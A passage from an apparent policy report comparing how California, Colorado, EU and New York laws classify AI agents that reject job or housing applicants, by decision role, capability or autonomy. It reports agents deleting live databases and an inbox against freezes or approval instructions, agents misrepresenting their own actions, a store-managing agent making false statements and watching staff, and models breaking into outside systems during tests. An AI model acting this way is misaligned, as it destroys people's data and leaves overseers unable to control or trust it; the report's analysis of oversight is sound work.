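Colorado's letter is only for people with an adverse outcome, so the last 30 applicants get just the advance notice. But the manager spent all her time on these 30, whom the agent had already favored, and no person looked at the other 370.

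The EU results could have been different if the supplier's documents had consistently excluded hiring, but the employer might then have taken on the provider's duties by giving the agent this task.

### If the manager reads every file

Now suppose the agent only proposes the changes, and the manager reads all 400 applications before any change takes effect. Everything else stays the same.

| Law | Manager sees only the last 30 | Manager reads all 400 first |
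|---|---|---|
| California's privacy rule | Covered for the 370, and probably for the 30 | Not covered, if she meets all three requirements for human involvement |
| Colorado's act | Covered | Probably covered, unless the employer can show independent review |
| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk |
| GDPR Article 22 | Applies to the 370 | Probably does not apply, if her review is genuine |

The change matters most in California, where the applicants lose their rights to a notice and an explanation, and in return a person reads their applications. That is a reasonable exchange if the person actually reads them, but doing so takes a long time. At five minutes each, 400 applications would take the manager more than 33 hours. She spent 20 seconds on each of the last 30. At that pace she would finish in a little over two hours, but 20 seconds is barely enough time to open a CV, let alone compare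 it with the agent's score.

In Colorado, the agent's scores can still influence her decisions, and the attorney general's October draft would presume that they did whenever her decision matched the agent's. The presumption would not apply to an applicant she interviewed even though the agent recommended rejecting them. The act could therefore apply to one applicant but not another in the same pile, and an employer that wants to avoid it would need records for each one.

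Nothing changes under the EU's AI Act because, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes, human involvement has no effect on the classification.

The timing of human review also matters. If the agent rejects 370 people and the manager reads their files the next day, she is reviewing decisions the agent has already made. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, takes this view of British law, saying in *Meaningful human involvement* that the reviewer must be able to influence a decision "before it is applied". California's rule does not mention timing, but its test is whether the business used the output to make a decision without human involvement, and a business does this when its agent sends a rejection before anyone reads the file.

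The ICO also requires human involvement for every candidate, "not just those who score highly". The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* adds that a human must decide whether each candidate goes on to the next stage. Neither document binds California's regulator, but both support applying the regulator's similar test to each applicant separately.

### Agents that damaged data or lost money

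The best-known real cases are very different from the 400 applications. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether office agents can be led into making harmful changes, summarizes three reports of agents that deleted data. Gardhouse and colleagues describe Project Vend, in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office vending machine.

| Case | Channel | Action and effect | Human role | Covered? |
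|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Coding agent with access to a live database | Deleted the database, affecting records on more than 1,200 executives and companies | Had frozen changes to the code | No: no decision about a person |
| PocketOS | Cursor coding agent, using Claude, with access to cloud systems | Deleted the company's database and backups, disrupting services for customers | No approval reported | No: no decision about a person |
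| OpenClaw | Agent with access to a researcher's mailbox | Began deleting her inbox | Had told it to wait for approval | No: no decision about a person |
| Project Vend, 2025 | Claude, managing stock and prices | Sold metal cubes below cost and lost money | Staff talked it into discounts | No: office snacks are not a listed subject |

The agents made all three deletions through tools that resemble items on the exclusion lists, such as databases and data storage. But the laws would not have applied even without the exclusions, because the agents did not judge people.

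This can leave a person unprotected even when the harm to her is serious. Suppose the database that Replit's agent deleted had held job applications. Every applicant would have lost her chance of a job, like the 120 in the invented case. But California's rule would probably not apply, because the agent would not have made a choice about any applicant. Colorado's act uses the broader word "action", which might help her, but the action must be "about a consumer", and deleting a whole database is hard to describe that way. She would have to rely on other law, such as rules on keeping personal data secure.

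Replit's agent also misrepresented some of its own behavior, according to Bisconti and colleagues. An employer that asks its agent why it rejected someone could get an equally unreliable answer. The employer would do better to check the log of tool calls before explaining a rejection under California's or Colorado's rules.

Claude's pricing in Project Vend is closer to a decision about people, because Claude gave some customers better prices than others and offered steep discounts when employees pressed for them. Anthropic later repeated the experiment with improved models and a second agent acting as chief executive, and got better results in its own offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

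Suppose an agent with the same weakness set rents, so that tenants who argued with it paid less than tenants who didn't. Colorado's act could cover the higher rents if they were likely to seriously limit someone's access to a home. California's rule probably would not, because CPPA defines a significant decision as one that results in the "provision or denial" of housing, and a tenant who pays more still gets the apartment.

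Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. CNN reported a similar case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). But breaking into a system is not a decision about a person's job, home or loan.

Most of these accounts come from the people or companies involved, and Bisconti and colleagues mostly repeat what others reported. The accounts are good evidence that agents with broad access can do expensive damage, sometimes against instructions. They don't establish how often this happens, because nobody knows how many agents had similar access and caused no trouble.

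### Hiring and firing at Andon Market

The clearest public examples of an agent making employment decisions come from Andon Labs, an AI research startup that worked with Anthropic on Project Vend. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), in April 2026 the company gave an agent called Luna a corporate credit card, internet access and a budget of $100,000, and told it to open a shop in San Francisco and hire the workers.

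Luna wrote job listings on the recruitment site Indeed and interviewed candidates with the camera off, Moneywise reports. It hired two full-time workers, according to Fortune (2026). Andon Labs told Blooloop, a news site for the attractions industry, that Luna "in the end made a hiring decision". Fortune also reports that another Andon Labs agent advertised for a barista at a café, screened the résumés, held phone interviews and made offers, "all autonomously".

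If those accounts are complete, an agent turned down the unsuccessful candidates and nobody reviewed the result, so they are the people these laws are meant to protect. Both states' laws and the EU's list hiring as a subject they cover. California's rule would cover Luna because Luna replaced a human decision, and Colorado's act would cover the same conduct in Colorado. In the EU, Luna would be high-risk even if someone at the company had approved each hire, because Andon Labs built it partly to recruit staff.

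None of those duties applied at the time. Even once they do, a startup could be exempt, because California's privacy law doesn't cover businesses below certain revenue and data thresholds.

The accounts may also overstate how independently Luna acted. Andon Labs formally employs the shop's staff, so someone at the company presumably dealt with their contracts. According to Moneywise, the company's operations team still approves significant purchases, and it may have checked the hires too. Andon Labs also gains attention by describing its agents as independent. Its account may still be accurate, but a regulator would need the logs to determine who made the decisions.

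The firing received more attention. In a post on 14 August 2026, Andon Labs called it the first time, to its knowledge, that "an AI boss has fired a human employee". According to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*, the company said that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and that problems continued despite warnings and extra training. Andon Labs asked Luna to review the attendance records against the shop's policies. But Luna first suggested a formal warning, and recommended termination only after the company gave it further guidance.

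"Fired by an AI" is a poor description because people at Andon Labs raised the question and gave guidance before the agent changed its answer. Despite its title, the OECD's AI incident database entry *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) also notes that humans were involved in the final decision.

If a manager sends an agent's recommendation back, the dismissal probably counts as a human decision under California's privacy rule, because she has evidently looked at the recommendation and has the authority to change the result. But the rule also requires her to analyze the output and the other relevant information. A manager who keeps prompting an agent until it recommends dismissal may never have opened the attendance records herself. If she hasn't, the employer could fail the test even though she wanted the dismissal from the start.

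Colorado's test would be difficult to apply for a different reason. The act covers recommendations that affect the outcome, and Luna's final recommendation matched what happened, but its original one did not. If the company had already decided to dismiss the employee before asking Luna again, the agent only agreed with a decision people had made. If the second answer persuaded the company, the agent influenced the decision and the act would apply. A regulator would therefore need to see the whole conversation, because the last answer alone could make the agent look more influential than it was.

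The California Civil Rights Council's employment rules were already in force and cover systems that only facilitate a decision, so they plausibly applied to both the hiring and the firing. But these are rules against discrimination, and firing someone for repeated lateness is usually lawful.

Another entry in the same database, the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), reports that Luna watched employees, made false statements about its actions and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of system errors. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it is weaker evidence than the company's own account. Watching staff could become part of a significant decision if the agent used its observations to assign shifts or recommend a dismissal, but it is not one by itself.

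Andon Market is also an unusual workplace. Fortune reports that the company guarantees the workers' pay and gives them full legal protection. Outsiders were watching the experiment closely. An ordinary employer that used an agent to reject 370 applicants would have no reason to publish a blog post about it.

### Are such decisions rare, or do they go unreported?

Both Andon Labs cases concern employment. Well-documented cases of a tool-using agent refusing someone a loan, a home, an insurance claim or a public benefit are hard to find. The leading US lawsuit over automated hiring, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns screening software rather than a general-purpose agent.

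One explanation is that companies still keep agents away from these decisions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in which 62 percent of respondents said their organizations were at least experimenting with agents. The index warns that such estimates are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. A company could also count as "experimenting" just by having an agent summarize its meetings.

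The *Index* itself is more useful for showing what agents can do. It documents 30 widely used general-purpose agents as of the end of 2025, using public information and correspondence with their developers. Several of its findings bear directly on the invented case:

- Eleven of the 30 agents advertise automated work across business functions such as human resources, sales and IT.
- Eight of the 13 agents for business workflows can act through customer-management connectors and update records.
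- Six of the 30 can start when an email arrives or a database changes, and then finish the task without human involvement.

A new job application arrives as an email, and rejecting it means updating a record, so by the end of 2025 businesses could buy most of what the invented employer used. Some products make this harder by default. For example, HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval for actions unless the customer changes the setting, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval.

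The *Index* describes products rather than the companies that use them, so it does not show how often anyone uses these features to reject people. It also leaves out specialized agents and those that companies build for themselves. This excludes dedicated recruitment agents, which are the most likely to make hiring decisions. Its cutoff date was nearly a year ago, and the market may have changed since then.

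The models are unlikely to be the obstacle. Bisconti and colleagues tested nine models on office tasks, including harmless ones set in contexts that the EU considers high-risk. The models refused only five times in 1,020 results from the harmless tasks. This is little evidence of how well they would screen applicants, but it suggests that they would usually do so if an employer asked.

There are better reasons to think that many decisions go unreported. A company whose database disappears notices quickly, knows roughly what happened and can complain in public. A rejected applicant gets a standard message, or none if the agent moved her application to junk, so she may not know there was an agent to report. For 21 of the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI, and business platforms generally leave that disclosure to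 the customer.

The employer may not know either. The ICO found that most of the employers it engaged with believed their recruitment tools only supported human decisions. The evidence it saw indicated that many rejections were in practice solely automated, because hiring managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In one ICO case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green, and the manager studies the green ones but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. If surveyed, that manager would probably say she makes the decisions herself.

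The ICO also cites a survey in which 37 percent of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely. Zinc, a background-checking company, ran the survey, and such companies have an interest in showing that automation is normal. The figure covers all kinds of software, and tool-using agents may be a small part of that. Even so, automated rejection is probably not rare. If the true figure were a third as high, about one in eight of these professionals would still be automating rejections entirely.

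People who record incidents also tend to look for other kinds of harm. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or security concerns for eight of the 30 agents. The documented security incidents mostly involved browser agents and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or other material the agent reads. Security researchers look for such flaws and publish them, but nobody searches an employer's applicant database in the same way for qualified people an agent rejected.

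The OECD's entry on the firing has a similar problem. It classifies the case as an incident by citing the shop's financial losses rather than the employee's loss of a job. Someone using such a database to count harmful decisions about workers might therefore miss the case.

Companies could check their own agents, but the records available vary by product. Ten of the 30 products in the *Index* provide detailed traces of the agent's actions. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only a warning when the customer reaches a usage limit, and for many business agents it is unclear whether the customer can monitor each run. Reading the agent's messages is a poor substitute for these traces because, as Bisconti and colleagues point out, a model can write a reassuring message while changing an access-control table in a harmful way.

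For automated rejections in general, poor reporting is therefore probably a large part of the explanation. The evidence is weaker for tool-using agents. Businesses have had suitable products since at least 2025 and have an obvious reason to use them, but no survey cited here distinguishes agents that reject applicants from older screening software.

The new laws should produce better evidence, though not all of it will be public. Colorado's letters will go to the people who were turned down, who can compare them and complain to the attorney general. Businesses will have to send the California Privacy Protection Agency a summary of their risk assessments. An employer that wrongly believes its managers make every decision will send neither a letter nor a summary, so the agencies will also have to examine some companies that report nothing.

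## Should agents be classified by decision role, capability or autonomy?

Decision role is the best test for deciding when a rejected applicant should get a notice and a human review, because it depends on what the software contributed to the decision. Capability is a better guide to what the makers of the most powerful models should have to do, and autonomy to how closely an employer should supervise an agent. No single test works for all three purposes. For example, a test based on capability or autonomy could miss a tenant wrongly rejected by a weak model or by an agent that needs a person's approval for every action.

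Decision-role rules regulate software according to what it contributes to a decision about a person. California and Colorado use them. The EU's list of high-risk uses is similar, but it classifies software by the use its supplier intends. Nannini and colleagues similarly argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect, not on its internal design.

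Capability classification sorts models by what they can do, or by a proxy such as the computing power used to train them. Legislators in California, New York and the EU have chosen it for the largest models, and some AI companies want more oversight of those models. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for outside evaluators. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) points out that much of his plan had already become law in Europe in August 2025. California may go further. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes new proposals there for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI labs.

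Classification by autonomy sorts agents by how much they do without human direction or approval. Its supporters are mostly researchers and people who write risk frameworks for companies. They often cite self-driving cars, which engineers sort into six levels of automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that companies build for themselves, traces such scales back to a ten-level scale for remote control of undersea equipment. The automated-decision laws in California, Colorado and the EU do not use autonomy as their main test.

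| Question | Decision role | Capability | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it catch harmful uses? | Yes for decisions about people, no for deleted data or break-ins | Some catastrophic risks, but not a small model's wrong rejection | Only in part, because it ignores what the agent can affect |
| Does it spare harmless uses? | Mostly | Users yes, model makers no | No, since a calculator can run unattended |
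| Can a firm know its status beforehand? | Employers usually can, suppliers of general agents often can't | Usually | Only for one set of tools and permissions |
| Can a firm evade it? | Yes, through token review or an excluded product name | Yes, by training a smaller model on a larger one's output | Yes, by adding someone who approves everything |
| Does it last? | Well | Only with regular updates | Fairly well, but each agent needs frequent reclassification |

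### Decision role and the harms it misses

A decision-role test lasts well because it does not depend on a particular technology. The same definition can cover a spreadsheet formula, a scoring model or an agent if each plays the same part in rejecting someone. The test also does not cover most harmless software, including an agent that only pays invoices.

A landlord or employer can usually tell in advance that it is making a covered decision, even if it is unsure how much human review is enough. This is harder for suppliers of general-purpose agents under the state laws, because they can't know every use when they sell the product. The two states' test of actual use covers uses that no supplier foresaw, but it gives suppliers less certainty about their obligations than the EU's test of intended use.

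More exact statements of purpose would help both providers and regulators. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, recommends that providers describe an intended purpose precisely enough for someone to test it. "Office productivity" would presumably be too vague, but an auditor could test "Ranks applicants for warehouse jobs from English-language CVs" by giving the agent a stack of CVs and checking the results. Ferrario's argument is conceptual and was not tested in real audits.

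The bigger gap is that decision-role laws do not cover harm that involves no decision about a person, such as when an agent deletes a company's database or enters strangers' computer systems. Other rules sometimes cover these cases. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the AI Act required a report of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but that it may not require one for future incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the European Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

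Companies can try to escape a decision-role law by adding token human review, as critics fear in California, or by moving a model into a product with an excluded name, which might work in Colorado. Colorado's material-influence test addresses the first loophole and California's conditional exclusions address the second, so a law with both would be much harder to evade.

### Capability thresholds in three laws

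Lawmakers use the number of arithmetic operations in a model's training as a stand-in for capability. A common rule of thumb estimates this as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of text fragments the model trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion fragments therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, which is just under the EU's threshold and less than a tenth of the one in California and New York.

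| | EU rules for general-purpose models | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Annual revenue | No threshold | Over $500 million for the fullest duties | Over $500 million for the fullest duties |
| Evaluation of capabilities | Can bring a model into the top class | Large developers set their own thresholds | Large developers set their own thresholds |
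| Start date | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The EU AI Act's *Article 51* defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Act classifies models with "high impact capabilities" as posing systemic risk and gives their makers extra duties. It presumes that a model above the compute threshold has such capabilities. Technical evaluations and benchmarks can also show that a model qualifies, and the Commission can designate one with equivalent capabilities or impact, according to Prighter's copy of the rules, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*.

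AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, sets out two tiers of AI developer. A company that trains a model above the law's compute threshold is a frontier developer, and it must publish basic facts about the model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must explain how the company decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, so the law uses compute and revenue to determine who needs a plan but lets the company set the capability threshold.

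The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) copies most of this but sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The original act defined a large developer by its spending on compute. An amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

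### A weak model can reject a tenant

A landlord's AI agent might run on a small, free model trained with 10^23 operations. The agent reads an applicant's court record, mistakes a dismissed eviction case for an eviction, and marks her as rejected. The landlord then uses the most powerful model on the market to fix the spelling in his standard lease.

The small model's training compute is a thousandth of California's threshold, so the model triggers no duties under SB 53. The powerful model is above the threshold, so its maker must publish a safety plan if its revenue is high enough, even though this customer used the model only to correct a few words. Colorado's act gives the opposite result. It requires the landlord who used the small model to explain the rejection to the applicant, but imposes no duties for the spelling corrections.

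Osmond and Jego (2026) write in *Mind the Gap* that a huge model that only generates text can't act on anything, while a smaller, older one in a loop with permission to write to a database is "highly agentic". Capability still affects how often the agent makes mistakes, but a model doesn't need much of it to change a record.

SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, so the tenant's case isn't a failure of the law. It defines that as a material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident where the model does one of a few things, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The developer has duties because of what other people, or the model itself, might do. The law places no duties on harmless users, such as the landlord who only wants his spelling fixed, even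 though it covers the model they use.

SB 53's reporting rules would also not cover many known agent accidents. A developer must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and other harm that results from a catastrophic risk. It must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that only erases a startup's database meets none of these conditions, however capable its model is.

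Compute and revenue are attractive criteria mainly because they are predictable. A company knows its revenue for the previous year and can estimate a training run's compute before starting it. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions annually, first by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether companies can learn their status early, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The EU's evaluation route is less predictable, since nobody can test a model before it exists, but it can identify a dangerous model that needed little compute.

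A developer can get around a compute threshold through distillation, which uses a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. New York's original act expressly covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, while California's did not, according to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' articles. The current text from the New York State Senate has no such clause either. Both states count compute from later fine-tuning towards the total, so a developer can't stay under the limit by splitting the training into stages.

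A fixed number also goes out of date. The EU set its threshold in 2023, and Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that, as of April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass it within months. The Commission had listed a review of the threshold for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but in April it had still not committed to changing it. Raising the number would keep ordinary models out of the top class, but it would not catch models that reach the same abilities with less compute through better training methods. California's legislature acknowledged that risk in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

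### One hiring agent at five levels of autonomy

The best-developed autonomy scale for agents, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), describes what is left for the user to do. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to work without its user's involvement. It treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability and tools. To show this, it describes how one agent, with the same model, tools and request, would work at each of five levels.

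The same exercise works for the warehouse employer's agent.

| Level and user's role | How the agent would handle applications | Covered by California's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The recruiter reads each file and asks the agent for summaries | No, if she reviews every file properly |
| 2. Collaborator | They divide the pile, and she can take over or edit its work | Yes, for rejections based on files that only the agent reads |
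| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks her what counts as experience | Yes, unless she reviews each application |
| 4. Approver | The agent stops only when it is stuck or needs approval for a rejection | Yes, if she approves without reading |
| 5. Observer | The agent rejects people, and she can only read the log or switch it off | Yes |

The model, the tools and the database are the same in every row. If the employer approves database writes in advance, the agent moves from level 4 to nearly level 5, and it moves back if the employer requires approval for each rejection. It does not quite reach level 5 because the user's only control at that level is an emergency switch, and many products also let the user interrupt and type a new instruction.

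Level 4 is the most troublesome for a regulator. A recruiter who clicks through 180 prompts has the same role as one who opens every file, although California's rule treats them differently. Feng and colleagues recognize the problem but leave open how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping". They add that an agent may not reliably identify which of its actions are important enough to need approval. It might ask before deleting a file but not before marking an applicant "incomplete", which could also end her chances.

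The paper's definition of a user would also create a loophole if a legislature copied it, because it includes another AI that asks the agent to do something. That is sensible for engineers who connect several agents, but an employer could have a second agent approve the rejections and call the arrangement level 4. To prevent this, a statute would have to require a human approver.

Legislators would also have to specify which scale they meant, because scales can use the same label differently. The compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several. In one, the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and contributes only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the user, at level 3, where the agent already leads the work.

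The word "autonomy" has more than one technical meaning. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, finds that many authors rely on an older textbook definition, under which a system is less autonomous the more it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of what it perceives and learns. A fixed script that rejects applicants overnight is therefore highly autonomous under Feng and colleagues' definition, because nobody is involved, but hardly autonomous under the textbook definition.

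### Equal autonomy, unequal effects

Autonomy alone is a poor guide to harm. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) therefore combines it with three other properties. Efficacy is how much an agent can change and how much those changes matter. Goal complexity is how many steps and subgoals it can handle, and generality is how many kinds of task it can do. The paper scores each property from 0 to 5 and calls the result an agentic profile. Its four examples are systems from 2025 or earlier, but they illustrate the method well.

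| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy score, but Claude can operate other software, while the worst AlphaGo can do is lose a game. Under an autonomy test that left out this difference, both would receive the same supervision.

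The efficacy scale does not fit office agents well, though. It sorts environments into simulated, physical and "mediated" ones, where an agent affects the outside world only through people. An agent that marks an applicant "rejected" in a live database fits none of these, because it is not in a simulation, it moves no physical object, and no person has to act before the applicant loses her chance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say the scale offers only initial guidance and needs refinement for particular sectors. A version for employment or housing would have to count changes to records as direct effects.

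Their advice on oversight is more immediately useful. They recommend stronger oversight for more autonomous agents. Periodic review may be enough for an agent that automates one task under supervision, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. They also point out that an agent's profile changes when someone adds a tool, gives it memory or uses it in a new place. Profiles can therefore be more accurate than a permanent label, but they take more work because somebody has to keep them up to date.

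### Measuring autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose a test called an assisted evaluation. The tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If not, the tester repeats the tasks with a user who gives approvals, then with one who also offers advice, and so on. The agent's level depends on how much help it needs to pass.

The test fits awkwardly with the paper's own definition, which treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, because it partly measures how good the agent is. A poor screening agent that needs constant help would get a low level, even if an employer let it reject applicants all night unsupervised. A very good one could get level 5 even if its developer designed it to consult the recruiter, as long as it could also finish without her. Approval settings would affect the result only if the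 tester left them on.

They would use such tests to support autonomy certificates. An outside body, perhaps a government agency or a nonprofit, would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. A change to any of these, such as a new tool that can manipulate a database, could invalidate the certificate. They suggest a faster renewal for minor updates, but an employer that added connectors every month would still need a renewal every month, and a regulator would need many skilled testers to keep up. The EU's AI Office, which has many other tasks, had 125 staff in late 2025, according to Gardhouse and colleagues.

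Measuring an agent's autonomy in actual use would be cheaper and would show more about how applicants are treated. An employer could record how many rejections a person approved, how long each approval took, and how often the person changed the result. This requires detailed traces, which only some products keep, and there seem to be no such published figures for agents that decide about jobs, homes or loans.

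### Is autonomy a sliding scale?

Osmond and Jego object to "levels of autonomy". They compared eleven official and private definitions of agentic AI with developers' technical documents, and they count such levels among four recurring mistakes. They argue that a programmer creates an agent by changing the structure, putting a model in a loop with tools, and not by gradually removing people from the process.

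A scale that measures only the absence of human supervision could give the same level to an unsupervised chatbot that can't change a database and an agent that can. The AI Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" does not distinguish between them.

The objection fails once the loop exists. *Mind the Gap* describes autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the action. An employer can require that step for every tool call, only for rejections, or not at all. These arrangements give the agent different degrees of autonomy, and the difference matters to the applicant. The paper also relies on levels when it argues that regulators have created a safe harbor for "Level 3 autonomous agents" by limiting the term "agentic AI" to levels 4 and 5.

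Whether a system can act through tools is a yes-or-no question, separate from how much it does without a person, which is a matter of degree. Osmond and Jego's practical advice still holds after the correction. They want regulators to examine permissions, system instructions and access controls, which an auditor can inspect, and to pay less attention to whether a model "reasons". That would suit the warehouse case well, because one permission determines whether the agent can reject anybody.

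### Regulating a product when the risk depends on its setting

Gardhouse and colleagues criticize the AI Act for regulating individual products, either models or systems, even though an agent's risks depend heavily on the tools and permissions a customer gives it after the sale. This problem affects classification by capability and by intended purpose. If an employer connects a mailbox agent to its applicant database, the danger to applicants rises, but the provider's duties may stay the same.

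They see SB 53 and the RAISE Act as an alternative because these laws use criteria for the developer as well as the technology. But the technology criterion still comes first, since a company becomes a frontier developer by training a large enough model. Revenue only determines which extra duties apply. As they point out, the focus on large developers may also miss highly capable agents from smaller companies.

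Ferrario points out a related difficulty: the AI Act has no auditable test for whether two systems in use at the same time count as the same one. Two employers may buy identical hiring agents, but only one may require human approval for each rejection. It is unclear how much test results from one installation would show about the other. Ferrario would compare the systems' intended function, the standards they must meet and how well they meet them. If human oversight were one of those standards, the two installations could count as different systems even though the supplier shipped the same software.

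The criticism applies less to California's and Colorado's main definitions, which depend on how a company uses software. It is a stronger objection to exclusion lists that name products, as Colorado's problem with agents inside databases shows.

Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to look at the tools, permissions and interfaces around an agent, and to use contract, tort and financial law. The direction is sound, but they leave the details to future work. A law still has to name someone who must act before an applicant loses an opportunity, and a supplier can't plan for a legal test that depends entirely on its customers' settings. Product rules remain useful for what the supplier controls, such as whether the agent keeps a log or can require approval.

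### Giving each test a separate job

A combined approach could assign each test to the duties it suits.

| Test | What it would decide | Who would have the duty | In the warehouse case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision role | Notice, explanation and human review | Employer, with information from the supplier | Applicants learn that an agent rejected them |
| Capability | Safety testing, risk plans and incident reports | Maker of a very powerful model | The model's maker tests it for catastrophic risks |
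| Autonomy | Strength of supervision | Employer and agent maker | Rejections need approval, or someone checks them quickly |

Existing law mixes the tests to some extent. The EU regulates hiring systems by their use and the largest models by capability. Its draft standard for risk management also requires providers of high-risk systems to consider autonomy, as Nannini and colleagues explain. Even SB 53 partly tests for autonomy, because it counts a cyberattack by a model towards catastrophic risk only if the attack happens with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

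If low autonomy removed an agent from the law altogether, employers would have a reason to add a person who just clicks "approve", and applicants would lose their notices and get very little in return. Autonomy should therefore affect how much supervision an employer must provide, but not whether the applicant has any rights. A careful human review can still count in the employer's favor when someone challenges a particular decision.

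Supervision should also depend on what the agent can access. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs constantly in the background but has only a calculator. It has high autonomy but can do little direct damage. An agent that can delete a company's only copy of its records should have a confirmation step or a reliable backup, even if it never makes a decision about a person. Such a rule would cover the database accidents that neither decision-role nor capability laws cover. It would have to be short and specific, perhaps a list of irreversible actions, to avoid requiring supervision of every office macro.

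The main drawback is overlapping duties. Nannini and colleagues map the AI Act and eight other sets of EU rules that an agent's provider may have to follow. A customer-service agent can trigger transparency duties under the AI Act, privacy duties under the GDPR and, if it works on an online platform, duties under the Digital Services Act. If it is used in credit decisions, the AI Act's high-risk rules can also apply. New York's RAISE Act expressly adds its duties to those under any other law.

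The burden would vary by company. The employer in the warehouse case would owe nothing under a capability law, and the model's maker would usually owe applicants nothing under a decision-role law. A company that builds its own powerful model and uses it as a hiring agent would have all three sets of duties, but such companies can generally afford to comply. A small firm that builds a hiring agent on another company's model would be worse off because it would face decision-role and autonomy rules while depending on a supplier for much of the information it needs to comply.

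Lawmakers have reduced some duplication. In California, a developer can include its transparency report in a document it already publishes about the model, and it can satisfy the incident-reporting rule by meeting an equivalent federal standard that the state has designated. New York allows similar substitution for incident reports but requires copies. An amendment to the EU AI Act lets the Commission limit some duties where product-safety law gives at least equal protection, but this covers AI in regulated products, not hiring agents.

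When all three laws apply to a hiring agent, the easiest way to reduce duplicate work would be to keep one shared log of what the agent read, which tools it called and what a person approved. That log could support the explanation given to the applicant, the employer's evidence of human review and the regulator's check on supervision. The laws would still require different documents, but the employer would not have to investigate the same rejection three times.
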